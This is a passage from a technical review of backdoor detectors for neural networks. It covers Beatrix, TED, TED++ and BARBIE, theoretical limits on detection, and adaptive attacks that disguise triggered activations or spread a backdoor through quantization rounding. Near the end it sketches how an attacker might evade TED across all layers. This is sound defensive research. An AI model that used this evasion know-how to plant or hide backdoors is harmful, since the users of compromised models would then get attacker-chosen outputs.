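Over the first three strengths, detection on GTSRB fell by about five percentage points at 1% false positives. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.2% to 51.7%, so nearly half of the triggered images got through, up from about one in eight. Ma and colleagues write that detection "slightly decreases" over this range, which is fair for GTSRB but greatly understates the drop on CIFAR-10. To achieve that drop, the attacker gave up only 2.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.5 points of attack success. Someone who downloads a model with 89.8% accuracy and has no clean version to compare it with has little reason to be suspicious.

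They consider Beatrix ineffective only at the fourth strength, where it caught 14.0% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, and they point out that the model had become much worse by then. Its accuracy of 69.5% would put off most users, but an attacker would be more likely to stop at the third strength. Allowing more false alarms helps, and with a 5% false alarm rate Beatrix still caught 83.3% of triggered images at that strength.

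The test used 500 clean and 500 triggered images per model, so the 1% threshold depends on about five clean images. Sampling error of a few points is likely, but it can't explain a 35-point fall. The comparison also starts from the weakest disguise rather than a model with no disguise, so the full effect could be slightly larger.

Other tests suggest a larger loss of accuracy. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), an attack that forced poisoned features to resemble clean ones on CIFAR-10 left a model with 75.58% clean accuracy and 80.84% attack success. With the paper's defence in use, clean accuracy in the same experiment was 90.03%, so the disguise probably lowered it by about 14 points. These losses shouldn't be read as minimums, because in both cases the people who designed the attack were also proposing the defence it was meant to defeat. An attacker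 with more time might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### The most that any detector can catch

Beatrix might have missed these images because its score was poorly suited to them, or because the attack left little difference to detect. A simple inequality helps to distinguish these two explanations.

Suppose a detector uses only an input's activations at one layer. Among inputs that the model puts in the target class, let $P$ be the distribution of those activations for clean inputs and $Q$ the distribution for triggered ones. Whatever score the detector computes, its threshold marks out a region $A$ of activation space in which it raises an alarm. Its false positive rate is $P(A)$, the probability that a clean input falls in that region, and its true positive rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities they give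 to any one region:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_{B} |Q(B) - P(B)|$$

The alarm region is one of the regions $B$, so

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = Q(A) - P(A) \leq \text{TV}(P, Q)$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 15% of triggered inputs. Raising that limit requires other information, such as another layer's activations or the original image. A larger clean reference set or a better statistic can't raise it.

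Even a detector that knows both distributions may not reach the limit. In the earlier example of two bell curves with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the total variation distance is 0.68, so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 68 percentage points. The best detector reaches that gap at a 16% false positive rate, where it catches 84% of triggered inputs. At a 5% false positive rate, the limit is 73%, but the best detector catches only 64%.

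The same inequality means that any gap between a detector's detection rate and its false positive rate is a lower bound on the distance. At the third strength on CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught 83.3% of poisoned inputs at a 5% false positive rate, so the distance was at least about 0.78, allowing for sampling error. At the fourth strength, it was at least about 0.35. The disguise therefore made the difference harder for Beatrix to use but did not remove it, and a better detector might have caught more from the same activations.

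Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related bound for a defender who judges many samples together. For $N$ independent samples that are all either clean or triggered, the total variation distance between the two cases is at most $N$ times the distance for one sample. If the distance for one sample is 0.1, the highest possible detection rate at 5% false alarms rises from 15% with one sample to at most 55% with five. This is one reason methods like SCAn benefit from waiting for more samples.

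### Why hiding at one layer may not hide at another

Because a network computes each layer from the one before, every region of activation space at layer $i+1$ corresponds to a region at layer $i$, made up of all the activations that the network maps into it. An input falls in the first region exactly when it falls in the second, so any detector at the later layer has an equivalent at the earlier one. It follows that

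$$\text{TV}(P_{i+1}, Q_{i+1}) \leq \text{TV}(P_i, Q_i)$$

The distance between the clean and poisoned distributions can shrink with depth but can't grow. If an attacker makes the two distributions identical at one layer, they are identical at every later layer, but they may still be easy to tell apart at earlier layers. For example, if the trigger is a yellow square that never occurs in clean images, the distance at the pixels is 1 no matter how the attacker trains the network.

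*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) describes the Wasserstein Backdoor, an attack that tries to defeat detectors like Activation Clustering by bringing the distributions of clean and triggered inputs as close together as possible at the penultimate layer. This does not by itself make the distributions similar at earlier layers.

The inequality is a reason to look at the earliest layers, or even the pixels, only for an ideal detector that knows what triggered inputs look like. A real detector has to recognise them from clean examples alone, and near the input, ordinary variation between images can mask the trigger's effect, as Chen and colleagues' poor results on raw pixels showed. The effect is easier to find near the output, but an attacker who controls training can suppress it there.

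Between the input and the final layer, a poisoned network still has to turn a stop sign with a sticker into something that the final layer classifies as a speed-limit sign. An attacker can hide the difference between poisoned and clean inputs at several layers at once, but each layer adds another constraint on a network that must also classify clean images correctly. This is why detectors such as TED++ follow an input through many layers, although *TED-LaST* (2025) describes attacks that can blur the difference across those layers too.

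### Does detection need assumptions?

Because a trigger can be a natural feature, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that detecting backdoors is ill-defined unless the defender makes assumptions. In classical robust statistics, an algorithm can remove corrupted data points because it assumes something about the good ones, for example that they are roughly Gaussian, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

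If they are right, every defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Khaddaj and colleagues go through the main ones:

- Latent separability fails against attacks like those of Qi and colleagues.
- Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape. A large, natural-looking trigger such as a hat gets around them.
- Others assume that poisoned examples never improve accuracy on clean ones. Poisoned images with correct labels can violate this.
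- A few assume that the clean data has enough common, useful features to train a good model without the rare ones. They can then guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed, but many features that models need are rare, so in practice the guarantee covers only a small number of poisoned examples.

Their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, is harder to violate without weakening the attack. If some other feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a more effective trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one instead. But a defender does have a reason to flag the planted trigger, because the attacker knows about it and intends to use it. An attacker may also accept a weaker trigger to avoid detection, as Qi and colleagues did with the blended one.

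The argument is strongest for someone searching an untrusted training set. A detector in live use also has a clean reference set, and can treat an input as suspicious if it is unlike anything in that set. This makes the task well-defined, but the detector can still flag unusual inputs that are harmless and miss attacks that resemble normal inputs, as the snowy sign and the tennis ball illustrate. Researchers have begun to deliberately build triggers from normal features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests an attack on the class "dog" whose trigger is made of pieces of a dog's face.

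### A proof that no detector works against every attack

Pichler and colleagues prove a theorem based on a similar idea. Their defender has the full training set and knows the clean distribution exactly, which is more than any real defender has. The defender doesn't know the attack and must decide whether the training set contains poisoned samples. The theorem covers every pair of clean and poisoned distributions whose total variation distance is at least $1 - \beta$. When $\beta$ is small, the two distributions barely overlap, so a defender who knew both could easily tell them apart.

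If the number of possible inputs is infinite, then for every detector there is some pair of distributions against which it does no better than guessing. If the number is finite, call it $|\mathcal{X}|$, a detector can guarantee an average error of at most $\alpha$ only if the training set is large enough. For large $|\mathcal{X}|$, the required size is roughly

$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

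A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean samples come evenly from all possible inputs, and poisoned ones come evenly from a secret, randomly chosen 0.1% of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999. But someone who doesn't know the secret group can't distinguish a set of poisoned samples from a set of clean ones until an input repeats. As in the birthday problem, the first repeat takes about as many draws as the square root of the group's size.

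With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the theorem requires at least $10^{3697}$ training samples for CIFAR-10-sized images and $10^{942}$ for handwritten digits. The requirement is feasible only for very small tables of data, such as the Iris dataset of flower measurements.

A corollary extends this result to judging single inputs. Suppose a detector is equally likely to receive a clean input to a clean model, a clean input to a backdoored model, or a triggered input to a backdoored model. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, the detector's worst-case error is at least one third. Accepting every input would also give an error of one third, because only the triggered inputs would be misjudged.

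These results rule out a universal detector, but Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in particular situations. The worst case includes clean distributions that look nothing like photographs, and the theorem doesn't require the poisoned data to produce a working backdoor. They also prove that a defender with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one who knows the attack, provided the possible distributions are restricted enough for the defender to learn from those samples what is abnormal. How much this helps in practice depends on whether the restrictions hold for real data and real attackers. Pichler and colleagues don't count keeping the detector secret as such a restriction, because they think a defence should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works.

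*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) reaches a more mixed conclusion by restricting the attacker. It describes a game in which the attacker changes a function's behaviour on one input, the trigger, and the defender has to recognise that input when it arrives. Defence is possible because the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. A defender can then efficiently protect any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence exists for the very broad class of all circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can carry out a great variety of computations, so the positive result gives little reassurance that they can be defended.

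Pichler and colleagues also criticise how researchers test their defences. Almost all the studies they looked at tested defences only on backdoored models and didn't report how often the defences raise false alarms on clean ones. If an operator checks a hundred downloaded models and perhaps one has a backdoor, most of the models checked are clean. Some newer work includes clean models, but often only a few. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* uses ten clean CIFAR-10 models. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on ten models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%.

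### Measuring influence instead of distance

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) accept in *BARBIE* that attackers can defeat measures based on clusters and distances, but argue that a backdoor's influence on the model's output is harder to hide. A backdoor has to change the output, so the activations behind it should have an unusual influence on the output, even if they lie close to normal activations.

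They measure this influence with a relative competition score. Split the network at a middle layer, and let $f_c$ be the part that turns that layer's activations into an answer. Take activations $v_b$ that lead to label $b$ and activations $v_k$ that lead to label $k$. The score is the smallest share of $v_k$ that changes the answer from $b$ to $k$ when mixed into $v_b$:

$$\text{RCS}_{b \to k} = \min\{\beta : f_c((1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k) = k\}$$

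Suppose $v_b$ puts label $b$ 3 points ahead of $k$, $v_k$ puts $k$ 1 point ahead of $b$, and the gap changes linearly as the two are mixed. If $\beta$ is the share of $v_k$ in the mix, the answer flips when $3(1-\beta) = \beta$, so the score is 0.75. A score above 0.5 means $v_b$ has more influence than $v_k$.

In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the target class's average score was 0.65 for a universal trigger, above the clean model's value, which fits the argument. But it was 0.17 for a dynamic trigger and 0.35 for Qi and colleagues' patch attack, both below the clean value. Zhang and colleagues explain that the activations in these two attacks influence only particular inputs. This is plausible, but it means a backdoor doesn't always show up as excessive influence, so the detector has to look for abnormally low scores as well as abnormally high ones.

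BARBIE judges whole models rather than single inputs. It needs no images, because it uses optimisation to construct typical activations for each label, but it does need some clean models to set the normal range of scores. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 clean models for each of four datasets and used 30% of them to set this range.

BARBIE detected at least 99.6% of models backdoored with Qi and colleagues' two attacks on all four datasets, and wrongly flagged between 0.29% and 3.65% of clean models. It did about as well against two attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed themselves, one that made triggered activations resemble clean ones and another that scattered them. When the defender had only clean models trained on a different but similar dataset, the average detection rate fell to between 78.7% and 94.7%, depending on the datasets.

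However, neither of their own attacks tried to make the competition scores look normal. Ma and colleagues' attacker directly targeted the Gram matrices that Beatrix uses, and nobody has shown that BARBIE would withstand an equally direct attack. BARBIE's weakest result against an existing attack is another reason for caution. That attack, DRUPE, targets image encoders and brings the distributions of clean and triggered activations closer together. BARBIE detected 74.4% of the affected models in one setting and 86.0% in another, with false positive rates of just under 6%.

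BARBIE's score also has a limit in principle, because it measures only the later part of the network. If triggered inputs had exactly the same activations as clean ones at the layer where BARBIE splits the network, the backdoor would lie entirely in the earlier part, and the later part could be an ordinary classifier.

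## Can the path through the layers reveal what one layer hides?

A stop sign with a sticker on it still looks like a stop sign, even when a backdoored model labels it "speed limit". In the first layers, which respond to shapes and textures, its activations should resemble those of other stop signs. Somewhere in the later layers, they have to change into activations that the model classifies as a speed-limit sign, a change that isn't needed for a clean speed-limit sign.

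Mo and colleagues built a detector based on this difference, called TED (topological evolution dynamics), and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. TED measures, at each layer, how close an input is to clean examples of the class that the model eventually predicts. In their slides, they call the path of a clean input "stable" and that of a triggered one "bumpy". They reason that examples of the same class cluster more tightly as they pass through a network, so a clean input should generally stay near its own class. Jebreel and colleagues' comparison of layers is consistent with this, since clean images moved towards their class average earlier than triggered ones did.

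### What "topological" means here

TED measures closeness by rank. At each layer, it sorts the clean reference examples by their distance from the new input and records the position of the first one from the predicted class. A rank of 25 means that 24 examples from other classes are closer to the input than any example from the predicted class.

Ranks make the layers comparable. One layer may have 65,000 activations and another 512, so a distance of 10 could be small in the first and large in the second, but a rank of 25 means the same thing in both. Ranks also stay the same if every activation in a layer doubles.

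Mo and colleagues call this approach topological because they think of each input as having a neighbourhood of nearby points. They use the word a little loosely, since topology studies properties that survive any continuous stretching, and stretching can change the order of an input's neighbours. If one neighbour is 1 unit to the east and another is 2 units to the north, the eastern one is nearer, but stretching the space threefold from east to west makes the northern one nearer. TED uses only the order of the distances, but that order still depends on how distance is measured.

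Elsewhere in machine learning, "topological" often refers to persistent homology, which links points at gradually increasing distances and tracks which loops and holes appear and how long they last. TED does not look for loops or holes. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, applied persistent homology to neurons, treating two neurons as close if their activations were strongly correlated. Backdoored models had long-lasting loops that joined early layers to late ones, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as shortcuts from the trigger to the answer. Their method is for checking whole models rather than single inputs. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) uses persistent homology to study the activations of language models, including some with backdoors.

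### From ranks to an anomaly score

The defender needs $m$ clean examples from each of $C$ classes. TED then works as follows.

1. Run the $Cm$ reference examples through the model and store their activations at $N$ layers. By default, Mo and colleagues use all the convolutional layers.
2. For a new input $x$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$, sort the reference examples at each layer $\ell$ from nearest to farthest, $v_{(1)}, v_{(2)}, \dots$, and record the rank of the first one whose class $y$ matches the prediction:

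$$K_\ell(x) = \min\{k : y(v_{(k)}) = \hat{y}\}$$

3. Collect the ranks into one list, $K(x) = (K_1, K_2, \dots, K_N)$.
4. Compute the same list for every reference example, leaving that example out of its own ranking, and fit a principal component analysis (PCA) to these clean lists.
5. Flag the new input if its list fits the PCA model worse than a threshold allows. The default threshold rejects 5% of the reference examples.

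PCA finds the few directions along which the clean lists vary most, then approximates any list by its position along those directions alone. Clean lists lose little in the process. Le and colleagues, who use the same kind of model in TED++, write the anomaly score as the squared difference between a list and its approximation $\hat{K}(x)$:

$$e(x) = \lVert K(x) - \hat{K}(x) \rVert^2$$

This invented example has five layers and 100 reference signs, ten from each of ten classes. The model labels two new signs "speed limit".

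| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the clean signs | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| New speed-limit sign, clean | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| New stop sign, triggered | 9 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 1 | 601 |

Suppose clean signs vary mainly in the first two layers, and PCA keeps the single direction (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, 0). The clean sign differs from the average by (3, 4, 0, 0, 0). Its position along the direction is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, so PCA approximates the difference as (3.84, 2.88, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of about 2. The triggered sign differs from the average by (4, 9, 23, 7, 0), and most of that difference lies outside the direction PCA kept. Its squared error is about 601, and layer 3 contributes 529 of it.

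The last layer alone would not have distinguished the two signs, because both have rank 1 there. The first layer barely separates them either, with ranks of 8 and 9. They differ in the middle layers, where the triggered sign's activations are still among those of the stop signs.

A clean input that the model misclassifies could follow the same path as a poisoned one. If the model mistakes a clean but faded stop sign for a speed-limit sign, the image's activations probably also start close to those of stop signs and shift toward speed-limit signs only in later layers. TED can't distinguish this shift from one caused by a trigger, so some of its false alarms are likely to be ordinary errors, which an operator might not mind being warned about.

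### An attack that combines two kinds of trigger

Mo and colleagues built an attack called SSDT ("source-specific and dynamic-trigger") to show what earlier detectors miss. The attacker controls training and produces a different trigger for each image, as in Nguyen and Tran's attack. The trigger works only on images from a chosen source class, as in Tang and colleagues' attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of triggered images from the source class, while the model correctly classified 93.4% of triggered images from other classes.

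Each detector received 1,000 clean images and a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate on images without a trigger. The test set included images with a working trigger, images with no trigger, and images from other classes with an inactive trigger, which the model still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Share flagged | TED | Beatrix | SCAn | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Working trigger | 100% | 82.5% | 44.0% | 0.5% |
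| MNIST | No trigger | 5.0% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| MNIST | Inactive trigger | 1.3% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Working trigger | 100% | 90.0% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | No trigger | 5.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inactive trigger | 4.0% | 46.7% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| GTSRB | Working trigger | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| GTSRB | No trigger | 4.6% | 4.1% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| GTSRB | Inactive trigger | 0.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

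TED caught every working trigger. SCAn did almost as well on GTSRB, and Beatrix caught between 82.5% and 100% of working triggers on the three datasets while falsely flagging at most 4.6% of ordinary images. Mo and colleagues' conclusion that existing defences fail against SSDT is therefore too strong.

Beatrix's main problem was that it flagged inactive triggers, about half of them on CIFAR-10 and more on GTSRB. Counting these alarms as false positives makes sense for an operator who wants to block only wrong answers. But a generated trigger pattern doesn't get onto an image by accident, so an operator looking for attackers might find them useful. TED ignores most inactive triggers because it looks for a change of class, and those images stay with their own class through all the layers.

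### Other attacks on images and text

TED caught 91.6% of images with Nguyen and Tran's dynamic triggers on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on GTSRB. Beatrix caught more, 99.0% and 99.8%, but TED ran at a stricter threshold. If half the test images carried triggers, the published precision implies a false positive rate on CIFAR-10 of about 0.6% for TED and 4.8% for Beatrix. These figures therefore don't show which detector is better at ranking triggered images above clean ones.

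TED performed about as well as SCAn against TaCT, the source-specific attack that SCAn was designed to catch. With thresholds set to catch 95% of triggered images, TED wrongly flagged 0.75% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, while SCAn wrongly flagged 0.47% and 0.32%. TED can also catch the first triggered image, whereas SCAn needs dozens. Against a composite attack, which builds its trigger from ordinary image content, TED caught 94.7% of triggered images at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 92.1% for Beatrix.

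Mo and colleagues also ran SSDT on larger images, with 200 clean examples per class. TED's AUROC was 0.997 on 100 classes from ImageNet but 0.93 on PubFig, a collection of 83 people's faces. In another test, they fitted TED to ten ImageNet classes and applied it to ten others. It caught 93.5% of triggered images with 3.5% false positives, so clean paths seem to have a similar shape even in classes the detector hasn't seen.

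To reduce false alarms on models with no backdoor, Mo and colleagues tried a stricter rule on CIFAR-10 that flags an input only if its score is more than four standard deviations above the mean. The rule wrongly flagged 0.7% of inputs to a clean model and still caught 92.4% of SSDT images given to a backdoored model.

The text tests used BERT, a 2018 language model that Mo and colleagues set up to detect toxic tweets. The two attacks, EP and DFEP, change only the embedding of one trigger word (the list of numbers the model uses to represent that word). EP uses examples from the task, while DFEP uses unrelated text. DAN, another detector for text, uses the model's internal features.

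| Attack | Measure | TED | DAN | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP | True positive rate | 92.1% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| EP | False positive rate | 21.0% | 30.1% | 66.1% |
| DFEP | True positive rate | 94.5% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| DFEP | False positive rate | 19.0% | 21.4% | 48.9% |

TED had the fewest false alarms, but a detector that rejects one clean tweet in five would be hard to use. The small number of classes may be part of the problem. If the reference examples were in random order, the first one from the predicted class would rank about 10th on average with ten equal classes, but only about 2nd with two. In a two-class task, an input with no connection to its predicted class will therefore often have a normal-looking rank. For the text tests, Mo and colleagues recorded the ranks of several neighbours at each layer instead of just the first.

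TED can work well without every layer. Its accuracy against SSDT mostly stayed above 90% when it used a random selection of the convolutional layers in an 18-layer network. But on a four-layer network with the composite attack, AUROC was 0.74 with convolutional layers alone and 0.98 once Mo and colleagues added the other layers. They suggest that convolutions in such a shallow network don't extract features well enough for neighbour ranks to be informative.

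### Attacks aimed at TED

A rank changes in jumps, so an attacker can't train a model to reduce it directly, whereas Ma and colleagues' attacker could train one to match Gram matrices. Mo and colleagues tried three indirect attacks instead. The first pulled triggered activations closer to the target class than to other classes, the second pulled them towards the centre of the target class at the penultimate layer, and the third made them match target-class activations in the first few layers. TED still caught every triggered image, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the attack matched the first few layers, the ranks remained abnormal in the middle layers.

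These results are encouraging but limited. Mo and colleagues ran the three attacks only on MNIST, the easiest of their datasets, and at a single strength. Attack success and clean accuracy both stayed above 99%, so the attacker could have strengthened the disguise and accepted some loss in either. In Ma and colleagues' earlier test of Beatrix on CIFAR-10, detection fell sharply as they strengthened the disguise.

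Mo and colleagues also tried relabelling some clean source-class images as the target class, so that triggered images would have apparently legitimate neighbours. TED caught every triggered image until the share of relabelled images passed 20%. At 50%, it caught only half of them, but the model's accuracy on the target class had also fallen to 50%.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes another attack, which evades TED more effectively. It exploits quantization, a routine step that makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. The attacker plants the backdoor by choosing which weights to round up and which to round down. TED performed poorly in most settings, possibly because the rounding spreads the backdoor's influence over all the layers and leaves no sharp change in the ranks.

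The group behind TED has published two revisions that address its faults, TED-LaST and TED++. Leo Yu Zhang and Wei Luo, for example, co-wrote both TED and TED++. The group's familiarity with the method helps them find these faults, but most of the evidence for all three detectors comes from people who designed them.

### When the deviations are small

*TED-LaST* deals with attacks that deliberately distort how activations are distributed across the layers, including Qi and colleagues' two attacks. Under such attacks, the ranks of a triggered input may be only slightly unusual at each layer. TED can miss these small deviations because it fits one PCA model to all classes and treats all layers alike.

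Suppose clean speed-limit signs often have a rank of about 15 in the middle layers because several other classes look similar, while clean stop signs nearly always have a rank of 1. In a single statistical model of all classes, a rank of 15 is fairly normal, so an input that the classifier labels "stop" can have that rank without raising an alarm, even though clean stop signs almost never do.

*TED-LaST* uses the class labels to track each class's trajectories separately and fits a detector for each class, which leaves each detector with fewer clean examples to learn from. It also adds up an input's deviations over the layers, so that many small deviations can produce a large total, and gives more weight to the informative layers.

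*TED-LaST* uses modularity to decide which layers are informative. Modularity is a measure from network science of how much more often linked points belong to the same group than they would by chance. With ten equal classes, 10% of links would fall within a class by chance. If 90% of the links at a layer join examples of the same class, its modularity is 0.8, and if only 30% do, it is 0.2. A high rank is more suspicious at the layer with modularity 0.8, because at the other layer even clean inputs have many neighbours from other classes.

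### When the nearest neighbours are far away

The other weakness is that ranks record only the order of an input's neighbours, not how far away they are. Suppose clean speed-limit signs are typically 3 units apart at some layer, and a triggered stop sign is 9 units from the nearest speed-limit sign and 10 from the nearest sign of any other class. The triggered sign is far from the clean data, but its rank is still 1, the best possible.

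Le and colleagues argue that this happens often. The clean activations of a class occupy a thin, curved region of activation space, which they call a submanifold, and most of the space around it is empty. A triggered input can fall in this empty space and still have a target-class example as its nearest neighbour. In high-dimensional spaces, the nearest and farthest examples also tend to be at similar distances, which makes their order less meaningful.

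In plots of a backdoored CIFAR-10 model's activations at four layers, triggered images started among the clean ones, moved away, and rejoined them near the end. At one layer, most had left the clean region but still had the best possible rank. Plots that reduce hundreds of dimensions to two can distort distances, so the detection results are better evidence.

TED++ puts a "tube" around the clean activations of each class and treats everything outside it as abnormal. The radius of the tube at layer $\ell$ is

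$$\tau_\ell = \max_{c}\; \max_{v, v' \in N_c(x)} \lVert h_\ell(v) - h_\ell(v') \rVert$$

Here $N_c(x)$ contains the $\lceil \beta m \rceil$ clean examples of class $c$ that are nearest to the new input, and $\beta$ is normally 0.5. With ten examples per class, TED++ takes the five nearest from each class, finds the largest distance between any two of them, and uses the largest result from any class. It then compares the radius with the distance from the input to $v^*$, the nearest example of the predicted class:

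$$R_\ell(x) = \begin{cases} Cm & \text{if } \lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(v^*) \rVert > \tau_\ell \\ K_\ell(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An input outside the tube gets the worst possible rank, and one inside keeps its ordinary rank. If the radius in the example above is 4, the triggered stop sign is outside because it is 9 units from the nearest speed-limit sign. With 100 reference signs, its rank changes from 1 to 100. The rest of the procedure is the same as in TED.

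The paper defines the radius inconsistently. In discussing the choice of $\beta$, Le and colleagues instead compare the input's distance from its nearest neighbour with the distances between that neighbour and other clean examples. The two rules can differ widely. With two examples per class and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula uses only one example from each class, so the radius is zero and almost every input falls outside the tube. TED++ worked well in that setting, so the experiments presumably used the other rule or something close to it.

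### Results for TED++

Le and colleagues tested nine attacks on an 18-layer network, with five clean images per class. The table compares AUROC for TED, TED++ and IBD-PSC, a detector that amplifies a model's activations and checks whether its predictions stay consistent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: IBD-PSC | CIFAR-10: TED | CIFAR-10: TED++ | GTSRB: IBD-PSC | GTSRB: TED | GTSRB: TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
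| BadNets | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Blend | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.89 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| WaNet | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| TrojanNN | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Dynamic | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| TaCT | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
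| SSDT | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The lowest AUROC for TED++ is 0.91, whereas TED falls to 0.62 and IBD-PSC is no better than guessing against SSDT. On CIFAR-10, however, IBD-PSC beat TED++ on five of the nine attacks, and TED did better against Blend and WaNet. Since a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, consistency probably matters more than a slightly higher score on the easy cases.

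On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, TED++ had an AUROC of 0.96 against the adaptive patch, 0.93 against TrojanNN and 0.88 against BadNets, but only 0.79 against SSDT. IBD-PSC did better on the first three but much worse on SSDT, where its AUROC was 0.34.

TED scores lower here than its first tests would suggest. Against TaCT on CIFAR-10, it originally caught 95% of triggered images with under 1% false positives, but Le and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.74, even with 20 clean images per class. The original test copied the settings of TaCT's designers, so the choice of network may explain much of the gap. TED may therefore do well on one network and worse on another.

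Le and colleagues found that TED++ worked best against Blend on CIFAR-10 with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 0.9. Smaller values made the tube so narrow that clean inputs fell outside it, and larger ones let a single outlier in the reference set widen it too much. TED++ needed far fewer clean examples than TED, and its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 0.95 with two per class.

Le and colleagues then removed some classes entirely from the reference set. If the model predicts a missing class, TED++ substitutes the most probable class that it has examples of. With 40% of the classes missing, average AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.87 on GTSRB. On TinyImageNet, with two examples per class, it rose from 0.81 to 0.88. They attribute the rise to less noise in the ranks when there are fewer classes to compare.

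### Do ranks escape latent separability?

Mo and colleagues present TED as an alternative to detectors that need clean and triggered inputs to be separable in a metric space. TED does not depend on the difference appearing at one chosen layer. But the ranks of triggered inputs must still differ from those of clean ones, so TED still assumes latent separability, only across the whole path through the layers. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could defeat TED if its triggered inputs stayed among clean target-class inputs all the way through the network.

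TED++ partly returns to using ordinary distances, since an input's rank now depends on whether the input is within a certain radius of clean data. Its better results suggest that TED lost useful information by keeping only the order of distances.

In a network that computes each layer only from the one before, the path contains nothing that the activations $h_1$ at the first recorded layer don't. Reducing the path to a list of ranks can't increase the total variation distance between clean and triggered inputs either:

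$$\text{TV}(K) \leq \text{TV}(h_1, \dots, h_N) = \text{TV}(h_1)$$

TED's advantage is that a defender needs only clean examples to see the difference. Once the network begins to group images by class, the defender can see that the activations of a supposed speed-limit sign are close to those of stop signs. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a different kind of detour in a language model, where the trigger's signal travels through a separate subspace between layers.

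An attacker can evade TED without copying clean activations exactly. At every layer the detector uses, the triggered input only needs a target-class example about as early in its list of neighbours as a clean input would have. To evade TED++, that example must also be close enough to put the input inside the tube. Matching clean ranks is easy at layers where those ranks vary a lot, but difficult at layers where clean inputs are already close to their own class and triggered inputs are not yet close to the target class.

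The attacker could try to shorten that stretch by making the trigger take effect earlier or by training the model to separate its clean classes later. Making the first few layers match wasn't enough in Mo and colleagues' test, but that attack didn't constrain the middle layers. A stronger attack would penalise the distance between triggered inputs and target-class examples at all the recorded layers. This would probably reduce accuracy by some unknown amount, because the network would have to treat a triggered stop sign as a speed-limit sign almost from the start while still recognising clean stop signs.

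Le and colleagues are more confident. They write that creating an attack with perfect inseparability "has proven infeasible", and that Qi and colleagues' conclusion about latent separability is therefore not entirely accurate. TED++ does detect both of Qi and colleagues' attacks well. But Qi and colleagues designed them to fool training-set filters that look near the output, so it isn't very surprising that the attacks leave traces at other layers. None of the nine attacks Le and colleagues tested was designed to match clean activations at every layer TED++ examines.

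## How much clean data do the detectors need, and how reliable are the reported results?

A company that has downloaded a model may have very few images it trusts to be clean. The number it needs depends on what the detector estimates. In published tests, that number ranges from 1,000 images for Xian and colleagues' Mahalanobis score to two per class for TED++.

### How each statistic degrades

Beatrix can work with few images because a badly estimated band affects only its own Gram entry, whereas inverting a covariance matrix combines the errors in thousands of entries. The bands are also wide enough to tolerate large errors. If clean values follow a bell curve, a MAD estimated from eight images is typically off by about 40%. Even if that estimate is 40% too small, ten MADs still reach four standard deviations from the median.

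Ma and colleagues found that Beatrix could still identify the target class with eight clean images instead of the usual 30. That result comes from the offline search for target classes, so it doesn't show how many individual triggered inputs Beatrix would catch with eight images, or how many false alarms it would raise.

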